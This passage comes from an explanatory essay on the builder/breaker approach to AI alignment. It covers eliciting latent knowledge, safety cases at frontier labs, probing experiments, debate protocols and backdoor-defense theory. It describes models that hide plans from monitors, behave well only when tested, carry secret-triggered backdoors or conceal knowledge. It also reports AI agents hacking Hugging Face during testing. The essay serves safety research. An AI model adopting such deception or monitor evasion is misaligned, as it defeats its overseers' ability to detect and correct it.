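With $p = 0.95$ this comes to about 99.3%. An argument that needed both $A$ and $B$, with no third check, would have a 90% chance of holding. The plan with more assumptions is much safer, so counting assumptions gives the wrong ranking here too.

Suppose the SmartVault's AI replaces the diamond with a replica that weighs the same and looks real even up close. The scale gives the usual reading and the guard sees a diamond. This makes both $B$ and $C$ false, and every argument fails because each needs at least one of them. The reporter may correctly answer that the diamond is gone, but the other two checks outvote it. If the reporter is a human simulator, it also wrongly answers that the diamond is still there.

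An author who estimates each assumption separately could easily miss how much this matters. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such a replica, and that otherwise each check is right 95% of the time. The scale and the guard are then each right about 93% of the time. If the three assumptions were independent, the plan would have a 1.1% chance of failing. The real chance is 2.7%, and more accurate scales or better-trained guards could never bring it below 2%.

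The owner's plan has a margin of one when measured in assumptions, but one story is enough to defeat it. The story also shows that the owner can improve the plan by adding a check that a replica can't pass, perhaps a test of how the stone conducts heat. The breaker then has to find another single cause that defeats two checks.

Demski himself warns against trusting the margin, because authors can raise it by lowering their standards for what counts as an argument. A paper could claim a margin of six, and a reader who looks closely might find none of its arguments conclusive. He would be delighted to have one AI safety measure with a single confident argument that it was adequate, even though its margin would be zero.

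### What a list keeps

A list of assumptions is most useful when people have to choose among proposals that all fail in the worst case. A critic in the discussion under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* made this point while arguing against the way people use the game. He agreed that researchers should tally the probabilities if they had to propose a specific scheme tomorrow. But he objected to doing so while they can still gather information, because they don't yet have to treat their uncertainty as fixed.

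Suppose whoever wrote the SmartVault lists has seen the counterexamples and has to choose. They give a 20% chance that training on easy questions selects the translator, a 30% chance that assumption 6 is true for operator labels, and a 50% chance that assumptions 6 and 8 are both true for AI help. Every other assumption stays at 95%.

| Estimate | Easy questions | Operator labels | AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
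| Before the search | 81% | 74% | 66% |
| After the search | 16% | 23% | 37% |
| After the search, with a 50% chance of honest assistants | 16% | 23% | 19% |

The numbers are invented, and other guesses would give other rankings. With these numbers, the search reverses the ranking. It removes most of the confidence in the first two proposals and a little under half of the confidence in AI help. The last row changes the ranking again because it includes a doubt that is not in any of the three counterexamples. The breaker had granted that the assistants were honest, but anyone deciding whether to use AI help still has to consider whether the assistants will lie.

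A list keeps a record of such doubts after the discussion has moved on. If somebody proved that people can learn anything gradient descent can learn, with similar resources, the breaker's story about science would no longer work, and nobody might have another for a while. Assumption 8 would be settled, but assumption 7 would still be unverified, and so would assumption 2, since ARC set labelling errors aside for most of its analysis. A researcher who kept only the history of the game would find no unanswered counterexample and might think the work was done.

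### Would a perfect list be enough?

A defender of assumption lists could reply that the SmartVault example only shows what a poor list can miss. A complete list of the argument's premises would have included the choice between the translator and the simulator, so nobody would have needed a breaker to find it.

It is very easy to write a list of assumptions that implies the conclusion. The single assumption "The reporter always answers honestly" does so immediately. It has the lowest possible count, but it gives developers nothing to work with. A useful list has to consist of premises that people can examine separately, and somebody has to show that together they imply the conclusion.

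Sometimes a proof shows this. Demski's favourite illustration is the quantilizer, a design for an AI system that deliberately avoids searching too hard for the best action. It starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and scores them. It then picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the original range, so

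$$P(\text{catastrophe with the quantilizer}) \le \frac{1}{q}\,P(\text{catastrophe with an ordinary action})$$

If one ordinary action in a million would be catastrophic and $q$ is 1%, the chance of a catastrophe is at most one in 10,000. The proof doesn't depend on what a catastrophe is, which Demski likes because every assumption about that would be another chance to be wrong. The proof also makes the trade-off explicit, since a smaller $q$ gives higher-scoring actions but a weaker guarantee.

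A breaker can't fault this inequality but can still doubt its premise. Ordinary actions may be dangerous more than one time in a million when a powerful system carries them out. The breaker can also question whether the guarantee is enough. Even if the theorem is correct, a system that takes 10,000 independent actions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. The developers needed a guarantee that covers all the actions together.

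So even with a perfect list of assumptions, the breaker can skip only the job of finding holes. Someone still has to look for plausible cases in which a premise is false.

For ELK, nobody could prove that a list of assumptions was complete, because Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what it means for a model to know something. Demski suggests that the game can help with this kind of difficulty too. Players who try to make a plan more precise keep getting stuck on the same words, including "agent", "optimization", "values" and "beliefs". This shows them which terms they have to define before anyone can write a better list.

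### How developers state their premises now

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to write safety cases, a form of argument borrowed from other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk.

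OpenAI published guidelines for its own training runs in September 2026, two months after AI agents it was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning (training by rewards) continues. OpenAI is still working towards full safety cases. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems develop complex new behaviour at each level of capability.

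The technical part of the argument covers three safeguards, and each supplies a premise:

- Training doesn't reward the model for misbehaving.
- The sandbox, a closed computing environment, keeps the model contained.
- Live monitoring catches misbehaviour in time for somebody to respond.

The guidelines also describe evidence and precautions for each safeguard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. The article also notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover later use of a model inside or outside the company.

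OpenAI also assigns someone the breaker's role. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜淑情 reports that a different team member must write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and assesses the risk independently. The team responsible for the training run must respond. Then a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

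This is close to one round of builder and breaker, with the premises and the failure stories in the same set of documents. The main difference is that in ARC's game a single plausible story defeats the proposal, whereas at OpenAI senior leaders judge how serious the story is. On one point OpenAI's rule is almost as strict as ARC's. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI plans to pause all affected runs immediately. It wouldn't have to wait for evidence that a model had used the hole.

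Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, welcomed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but didn't think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One heading calls for completeness about the remaining risks, and he commented that he still worried about "the enumeration pattern". The SmartVault's first list is a reason to share that worry, because an author can honestly check off every known item while the decisive one is missing. A good dissenter might find the missing item if allowed to look beyond the list.

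Anthropic's Risk Reports also combine premises with failure stories. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company plans to publish one every three to six months. Each is to include threat models of how serious harm could come about, evidence, mitigations, an analysis of the risk and a review of past decisions. Anthropic says it will work towards regular, comprehensive and public review by outsiders, but it doesn't promise to obtain it.

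Outsiders can check a written argument even if they took no part in the search that produced it, but they have much less to check if they are given only the verdict "we couldn't think of a way it fails". In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Sam Bowman of Anthropic said that outside reviewers had checked the facts in an earlier report and written their own assessment. They disagreed with some details but agreed that Anthropic had shown the risk to be very low.

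*Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* gives an idea of how much work an audit takes. Six people spent about a day a week for three months on a safety case from Google DeepMind. The company clarified what it meant by the main claim and could comment on a draft of the review, but was otherwise little involved. The reviewers first read the case independently and noted their concerns, then analysed its scope and purpose and the structure of its claims, arguments and evidence. This order seems sensible, because a reviewer who starts with the case's own structure may find it harder to notice what is missing.

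Developers now also claim something like a safety margin. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection meant to limit harm if any one of them fails. OpenAI had learned from the Hugging Face incident not to rely on sandboxing alone. The company depends more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain that a model is aligned, and more on alignment and controls built into the surrounding system once more people have access to the model.

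The layers add less protection if one cause could defeat several of them. A model that hid its intentions might pass the alignment tests and get past monitors that read its reasoning, leaving the sandbox as the only protection. OpenAI recognises part of this problem. It notes that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat, so before deploying a model, the company measures how well monitors can detect bad behaviour.

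A list of claims also lets a company divide the checking among specialists. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, which Apollo calls subversion, by testing four claims:

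1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Demanding evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while people used them inside the company.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Testers can investigate these premises, but the premises are less separate than their numbering suggests. Suppose a model has learned to behave well whenever it might be under test and to keep its real plans out of its written reasoning. Then the fourth claim is false, and the evidence for the third is weak, because a lack of detected attempts is informative only if the monitors would have detected them. The second claim could be literally true and still give no reassurance. Apollo plans to cover training incentives in one report and the other three claims in a second, where its assessors can check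 whether one hidden cause would undermine all three.

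## Checking counterexamples in trained models and in theorems

ARC's breaker only has to describe a bad reporter that training could produce, not show that training would produce it. Researchers can sometimes find out whether it would. They have trained models to give wrong answers in known ways and tested whether a method can still recover the models' latent knowledge. They have also formalized two failure stories, one about debate between AI systems and one about models that misbehave only on rare inputs.

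### Looking for beliefs without labels

A reporter trained on human answers can get a perfect score by predicting human answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid this by using no human answers. They looked for a language model's beliefs in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and output.

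Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. The researchers take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They run the language model on both texts and record the activations. To remove the difference caused by the last word, they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No".

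They then train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations and outputs the probability that a text is true. If it gives the two versions of a question the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, its loss on that question is

$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. The loss does not depend on the correct answer.

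On ten datasets and five language models, the CCS probes were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for models that favour one answer. Probes trained with correct labels reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe therefore seemed to track information inside the model rather than the model's written answers.

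The case for CCS depended on the premise that few other features in a language model are likely to be consistent in the way truth is. This premise would have looked fairly safe on a list of assumptions.

### What the probes found instead

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every yes-or-no feature of a question, a probe that tracks the feature can have zero CCS loss. For example, a probe could give $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ to every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse to every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, the lowest possible value. A probe that tracked the truth with a little uncertainty, giving 0.9 and 0.2, would have a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, which is worse than the letter-counting probe's loss.

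A second theorem covers uncertain probes. For any probe, one can choose the questions on which its answer should change and replace both probabilities on those questions with one minus their value. The first term of the loss stays the same, and so does the second after a small correction that makes the loss treat high and low probabilities alike. So for any probe that CCS might find and any pattern of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers and has the same corrected loss.

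Under ARC's worst-case rules, the breaker could stop here, but the theorems show only that bad probes exist. A simple linear probe of the activations may be unable to count letters, and training may favour probes that track the truth for some other reason. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what probes learn in three language models, using 50 random starting points for each method.

In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to half of the reviews, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. With the language model Chinchilla, CCS and two other methods that use no labels dropped to 50% accuracy in classifying the reviews, no better than guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

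Next, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, an expert whom everyone supposedly copies. Her opinion of each review was randomly positive or negative. The probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

The third experiment left out Alice's opinion of the text in question. Alice sorted example texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given. They did well on other topics, so they hadn't simply failed to learn the task. The other two methods mostly stayed accurate here.

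This third result is the closest to ARC's human simulator, because the probe's output matches what somebody else would say. Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to know whether the probes track a character's beliefs. In the second experiment, for instance, a probe could succeed by checking whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appears twice.

They also found problems without planting anything. On questions designed to tempt models into repeating common misconceptions, the probe's accuracy improved when the prompt asked for a literal reading. A probe that had found the model's knowledge shouldn't need that instruction. CCS also largely agreed with a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which activations vary most and ignores logical consistency, so the consistency loss had probably contributed little to the original results.

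A follow-up, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), states the assumption CCS had always needed, which is that once the method has removed the most prominent difference between the two texts, the next most prominent one is knowledge. This assumption is much easier to state after an experiment has shown a probe learning to detect the word "banana" instead.

A defender of CCS could repeat Burns's 2022 suggestion that perhaps only a few features resemble truth, in which case researchers could list them and pick out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is also roughly consistent. They speculate that methods with stricter consistency tests will run into the same problem.

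### Models that answer wrongly when they see a name

Correct labels rule out features like "banana", and probes trained with them did well in all of those experiments. But ARC's problem is about questions for which nobody has labels. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a probe trained on questions people can check still finds the truth on harder ones when the model itself gives false answers.

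The researchers trained each of eight language models separately on 12 datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. For example, when the prompt contains Bob, a model trained on addition accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 34 = 56. A model asked whether one sentence contradicts another looks for words such as "not" and "never".

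The main test trains a probe on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applies it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The researchers measure success by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a true item a higher score than a false one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then calculate how much of the gap between an untruthful and a truthful probe the new one recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{untruthful}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{truthful}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{untruthful}}}$$

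The untruthful value averaged 0.53 and the truthful one 0.87.

| Probe | Gap recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|
| Best method with labels | 75% |
| CCS, trained on Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| CCS, trained on all questions | 15% |

The best method recovered 89% of the gap when the researchers moved it from Alice's questions to Bob's without making the questions harder. Both percentages measure the share of the gap recovered, not accuracy. The 75% is an average and corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79. The best method recovered 92% on film and product sentiment but only 40% on science questions.

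The last row of the table shows that training CCS on hard questions made it much worse. This undermines its appeal, which was that researchers could train it on such questions without knowing the answers. CCS was also sensitive to wording. When Mallen and colleagues mixed at least ten styles of prompt for one of the models, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the share for the best method with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

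A probe could learn either the truth or what the model is about to output from questions that mention Alice, because the two are the same on those questions. ARC's builder faced the same ambiguity. Probes in the middle of the network usually learned the truth, but those nearer the output sometimes learned to predict the model's answer, and so repeated Bob's mistakes. The researchers therefore chose the earliest layer in which a probe worked nearly as well as in the best layer.

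That choice resembles ARC's penalty on late variables, which the breaker defeated with a counterexample in which the robber rigs the camera before stealing anything. Mallen and colleagues didn't try to build such a case, so their success with early layers doesn't show that the approach can handle it.

The quirky models are evidence against a stronger claim than ARC made, that training on easy questions will normally produce the bad reporter. A simple probe usually generalised to the truth. But Bob isn't much like the human simulator. His mistakes follow short rules about the text, whereas the simulator has to model how people reason. A linear probe is too simple to do that itself, so it could only act as the simulator if the network already represented human beliefs somewhere, and these were small models with at most 12 billion parameters.

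Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect Bob's answers without correcting them. They recorded the outputs of the probes in all layers on Alice's easy questions, and flagged any later question on which the pattern was unusual. They gave the method no examples of untruthful behaviour, yet its best versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. Such a detector might help even if nobody could solve ELK, since the SmartVault's owner could reject any plan it flagged.

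### Models with secrets

More recent experiments train models to conceal something. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give clues to a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word appears in neither the prompt nor the training data. The researchers could recover it by examining the model's internal computations or by methods that use only the text it writes.

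In a second study, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made the concealment more explicit by training three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One writes replies that suit a female user but, when asked, claims not to know the user's gender. The researchers judged each technique for uncovering the secret by whether it helped another language model guess it. The most effective techniques in every setting relied on prefilling, in which the tester writes the first words of the model's reply and lets it continue. Prefilling doesn't require access to the model's activations.

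The success of such a simple trick is encouraging, but it may work because the denial is a shallow habit. A reporter that had learned to model human beliefs would have no hidden answer to reveal, so it would give the same false answer however the sentence began.

Two papers look for knowledge inside the model in other ways. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal what it knows, whereas some earlier methods trained a separate decoder to interpret the activations. The persona is in effect a reporter, so it raises ARC's question of whether it has learned to say what the model knows or what people would accept. *MechELK* (2026) first locates features that seem to carry knowledge, then tests whether they are genuine or only correlated with it. It claims to identify hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer is wrong or evasive. Calculating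 such a figure requires an independent way to establish what the model knew, and that part of ELK still lacks a definition.

Experimenters can measure success in all these studies because they either planted the knowledge or could look up the answer. Mallen and colleagues explain that this is hard to avoid because, in a field where human experts struggle, there would be no correct answers to score the probes against. The SmartVault's undetectable theft is such a case. Experiments can therefore show that a method fails even on questions people can check, as CCS did, more easily than they can show that it works on questions people can't check.

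### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems on questions that people can't answer directly. Two systems argue for different answers and a person judges. One debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, the opponent attacks one of them, and they repeat this until the claim in dispute is small enough for the judge to check. An argument about a company's large software system might come down to which version of a code library the company runs, which the judge can look up without understanding the system.

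The early theory was promising because it showed that debate could reward the right answer even when the whole argument was far too long for anyone to read, as long as a person could understand every step. The proofs assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano recall in *Debate update* that nobody expected real debaters to have this. They had hoped that real debaters would still be clever enough to find the weak point in a huge argument.

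Researchers tested debate in 2020 with people in all the roles, using physics questions. The work went much like the game of builder and breaker. When dishonest debaters found a trick, the researchers changed the rules to stop it. For example, some debaters made a vague statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. The new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which didn't know how the debate had continued and so had to commit to one meaning.

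Then they found a trick they couldn't stop, called the obfuscated argument. The dishonest debater presents a long argument with a few mistakes that neither debater can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't point to a false step.

Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor smaller than some number $X$ and none larger. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but saying which would be a step towards factoring the number. The dishonest debater can also keep splitting each range into smaller ones.

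The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, that some step in the proof behind the fast test must be wrong, though it is hard to say which. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be right, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one. If the dishonest argument has 1,000 steps and one mistake, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

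Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool anyone, because the two arguments look so different. They worried more about the physics questions, where they found no reliable way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. An honest argument could also run to dozens of steps and fail if any one step was wrong. They concluded that debate might still verify arguments too long for an unaided person to check, but only if the arguments are small compared with the computation used in training, or robust enough to survive several mistakes.

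The honest debater in this counterexample knows the right answer. The failure comes from the assumption of unlimited computing power, which was explicit in the theorem, but readers couldn't tell from a list of assumptions how much depended on it.

### A protocol that asks for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the mistake. The two debaters now have different jobs:

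1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover breaks the question into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for those claims.
4. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that claim. The prover gains if the estimator's next set of probabilities, or the human judge in the last round, shows an error in the direction the prover predicted. The bigger the error, the bigger the gain.

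Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten claims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's figure is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller claims, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so a flaw the prover can't locate is now of little use to it.

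The main theorem gives two bounds on the prover's expected payoff. Let $d$ be the depth to which the prover splits the question, and let $\rho$ measure how sensitive the argument is to small errors. An honest prover who knows the answers can secure at least the first amount against any estimator. Against a suitable estimator, no prover can average more than the second:

$$\text{honest prover} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}} \qquad\qquad \text{any prover} \le \frac{P(\text{prover is right})}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta$$

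$\eta$ is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computation. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 3$, an honest prover can get at least $1/256$ (about 0.0039), while a prover who is right 80% of the time can get at most about 0.0031 plus $\eta$. $\eta$ must therefore be below 0.0008 to distinguish the two provers. The bound on the estimator's size grows with $1/\eta^2$, which is more than a million for such a small $\eta$, so "comparable effort" may still require a lot of computation. The bound also grows by a factor of eight with each additional claim per round, so the prover has to split questions into only a few claims at a time.

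The second bound also guarantees only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof constructs one using a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because it needs the true answers at every step. Training would still have to find such an estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the prover will nearly always be right if training reaches a certain kind of equilibrium, but they leave it to experiments to test whether it does.

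### The stability assumption

The first bound holds only for stable arguments. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each of its smaller claims is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, its conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. Critics would have to overturn a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to remove the majority, so this argument has a $\rho$ of 4. A proof with 1,000 steps fails if any step is wrong. Even if each step has only a 0.1% chance of being the faulty one, the proof can be certain to fail, so its $\rho$ is 1,000.

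If the prover can offer only an unstable argument, the estimator can defeat it by assigning slightly low probabilities to many claims, even if the conclusion is true. The protocol therefore rejects some correct answers. It still doesn't accept wrong ones, because the second bound holds without stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety.

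This is a good trade for a builder, though much of the original difficulty remains. The honest arguments in the physics debates were long, and one mistake could ruin them. An honest prover would lose under the new rules too, unless it could find a sturdier argument for the same answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest, as what they call an optimistic hope, that questions might divide into those that need exact reasoning, for which debaters could supply proofs that a computer can check, and those that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

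The guarantee also covers only average payoffs, so a judge can still get an individual debate wrong. The researchers leave open what happens if human judges make systematic errors, or if debaters hide information in how they word their claims. Entrants in ARC's contest had already met the second problem when reporters hid information in their answers.

Stating the assumption exactly also made an error much easier to find than it would have been with a vague requirement that arguments be "robust". An early version of the paper defined stability slightly differently, using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Three of the current authors found and repaired the error.

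### A game with exact rules

In the last example, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) made the game itself precise. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies backdoors, which are changes that make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. They were interested in backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates only while it sees signs that it is in training.

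An attacker and a defender play as follows, with functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a function $f$ from an agreed class, and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function $f^*$ from the class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
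4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which.

The defender sees the complete description of the function. A class is defendable if some strategy wins with high probability whatever the attacker does.

The second step is essential because attackers who could choose their own triggers could start with a function that already treats one input strangely and produce $f^*$ by moving that behavior to another input. The original and altered functions would then look alike, and the defender could only guess.

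With unlimited time, the best chance of winning that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC} \cdot \varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. If it is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in ten million, the defender should nearly always win. If the backdoor affects one input in 1,000, the defender may do no better than guessing.

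The defender wins by learning new functions from small samples of the suspect function's outputs, then taking a vote of those functions on the input in question. A sample that small will probably miss a rare backdoor, so the vote gives the output the original function would have produced. If the suspect function's output differs from the vote, the defender reports a backdoor.

That strategy can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what a fast defender can do. They proved three main results:

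- If an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, a fast defender can protect it. The reverse isn't always true, at least in a theoretical model where every program can consult the same random function.
- No fast defender can protect the class of all reasonably small circuits, given standard assumptions in cryptography. An attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that no fast method does noticeably better than guessing.
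- A very fast defender can protect small decision trees if all inputs are equally likely.

The defence for decision trees is simple enough to illustrate with numbers. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A random input follows a particular path of 15 checks with probability $1/2^{15}$, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 3% of inputs reach a leaf that deep.

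Suppose the backdoor affects at most one input in $2^{30}$. The two trees give different answers on every input that shares both the trigger's path in $f$ and its path in $f^*$. Such inputs therefore make up at most one in $2^{30}$, so the two paths must involve at least 30 questions in total, and one of them must have at least 15. The path in $f$ is unlikely to be that long, because the trigger was chosen at random after the attacker had chosen $f$. The defender can count the questions on the given input's path in the suspect tree and raise an alarm if there are at least 15.

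Christiano and colleagues call a defence of this kind mechanistic, because it examines how the function reached its answer instead of comparing many answers. ARC had suspected that solving ELK would also require looking inside the model.

Such defences don't extend easily to other functions. Checking every gate in a logical formula for unusual combinations of inputs can miss a backdoor. Thomas Read, who helped with the proofs, found a formula with a backdoor on a single input in which every combination occurs at every gate at least one time in eight when the formula's inputs are random. A defender might still succeed by first rewriting the formula in an equivalent form. In one such form, part of the formula switches on for only one random input in $2^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of input bits.

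### What the exact rules leave out

An attacker's strategy in this game either satisfies the rules or doesn't, so nobody has to decide whether a story is plausible. A theorem about the defender covers every strategy, including those nobody has thought of. The players also only need to compare two functions, so they don't have to define what a model knows.

The game, however, differs from the original worry about deceptive alignment. Defence is possible in the game because the trigger is chosen at random, but when a deceptive model misbehaves depends on its design and training data. Christiano and colleagues find defences based on learning unsatisfying for a related reason. If ordinary training produced a deceptive model, learning new models from its answers might reproduce the deception.

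The negative result may not carry over either. Ordinary training is unlikely to scramble a network the way the cryptographic attacker does, although researchers already find trained networks very hard to understand. Real developers can also examine the training data and the whole training process, which the defender in the game cannot do. In the proof about circuits, the attacker builds the backdoor with a secret key, and a defender who had the original key could easily detect the trigger. Christiano and colleagues would like to see versions of the game in which the defender knows more about how the function was made, to find out whether a fast defence then becomes possible.

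## How counterexample search can mislead

Researchers can follow every rule of the builder and breaker game and still misjudge which proposals deserve more work. Alignment researcher Alex Turner described one way this happens in the discussion under *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. The breaker names a speculative danger, the builder designs the next proposal as if the danger were real, and the breaker then names another. After several rounds, Turner says, the builder is exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may have lost touch with the actual problem. He gives hopes for worst-case solutions as an example.

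### Turner's diamond

Suppose developers first train a network to predict data and imitate people, then reward it for approaching a diamond but not for approaching other objects. In the breaker's usual story, the network models its own training process and learns to seek the reward instead of the diamond.

Turner conjectures that the network doesn't model its training process in any detail when the rewards begin, even if it knows how training works in general. The first updates might therefore strengthen a circuit that represents diamonds. Once that circuit produces the rewarded behavior, later updates have little to correct, so a circuit that models the training process may never develop.

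He acknowledges that this argument could be wrong. But he often sees breakers conclude that simple rewards won't work, instead of asking which training settings would lead the network to model the feedback process. As an experiment, he suggests taking a network that has learned by imitation, finding the concepts that drive its decisions, and observing which ones the rewards strengthen.

Researchers can check for this mistake by reviewing the proposals they rejected. They may have abandoned a good method if nobody ran an easy experiment that could have shown how likely a failure was. Another warning sign is a proposal with complicated parts that serve only to prevent a failure nobody has looked for.

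Demski replied that the rules already allow for this. He sees the game as a search in which players examine an option more closely, revise their estimate of it, and return to options they had passed over if the others turn out worse. The builder can answer the breaker with Turner's conjecture, or test it. Demski suspected that Turner had seen people treat counterexamples as final and forget to return to the options they had passed over. Turner agreed that he was criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version.

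This reply works better for Demski's rules than for ARC's. Under ARC's worst-case standard, a builder who finds the failure in only one of 1,000 networks still loses. The experiment would help only if it showed that the breaker's story couldn't happen.

### Do results from present systems carry over?

Turner and Demski still disagreed about how much such an experiment would prove. Demski found the conjecture reasonable for small networks, but he thought that a large enough network contains, before training, small subnetworks that happen to model the training process and others that represent diamonds. Training would then have to select between them.

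Turner answered that each update follows the direction that reduces the loss fastest. He expects this to favour simple features, such as detectors for edges in an image, which then steer later training. He accepts that the network may eventually model its training and perhaps deceive its developers, "but not right away". He also thinks Demski's argument proves too much, since it would apply to every loss function, even a perfect one. One reply in the thread accepted that the argument applies this widely and suggested that this might be the cleanest explanation of why alignment is hard.

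Demski would consider the worry about deception basically solved if somebody had a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process. He doesn't think the obvious measures do this, because the shortest program that fits a lot of data from our universe may well model the universe.

They also disagreed about a network that ends up wanting both diamonds and reward. Turner thinks this could be fine, because an agent can value several things. Demski's worry is easiest to see with two outcomes and two hypotheses about what is valuable:

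| | Value under hypothesis 1 | Value under hypothesis 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Outcome 2 | 2 | 1 |

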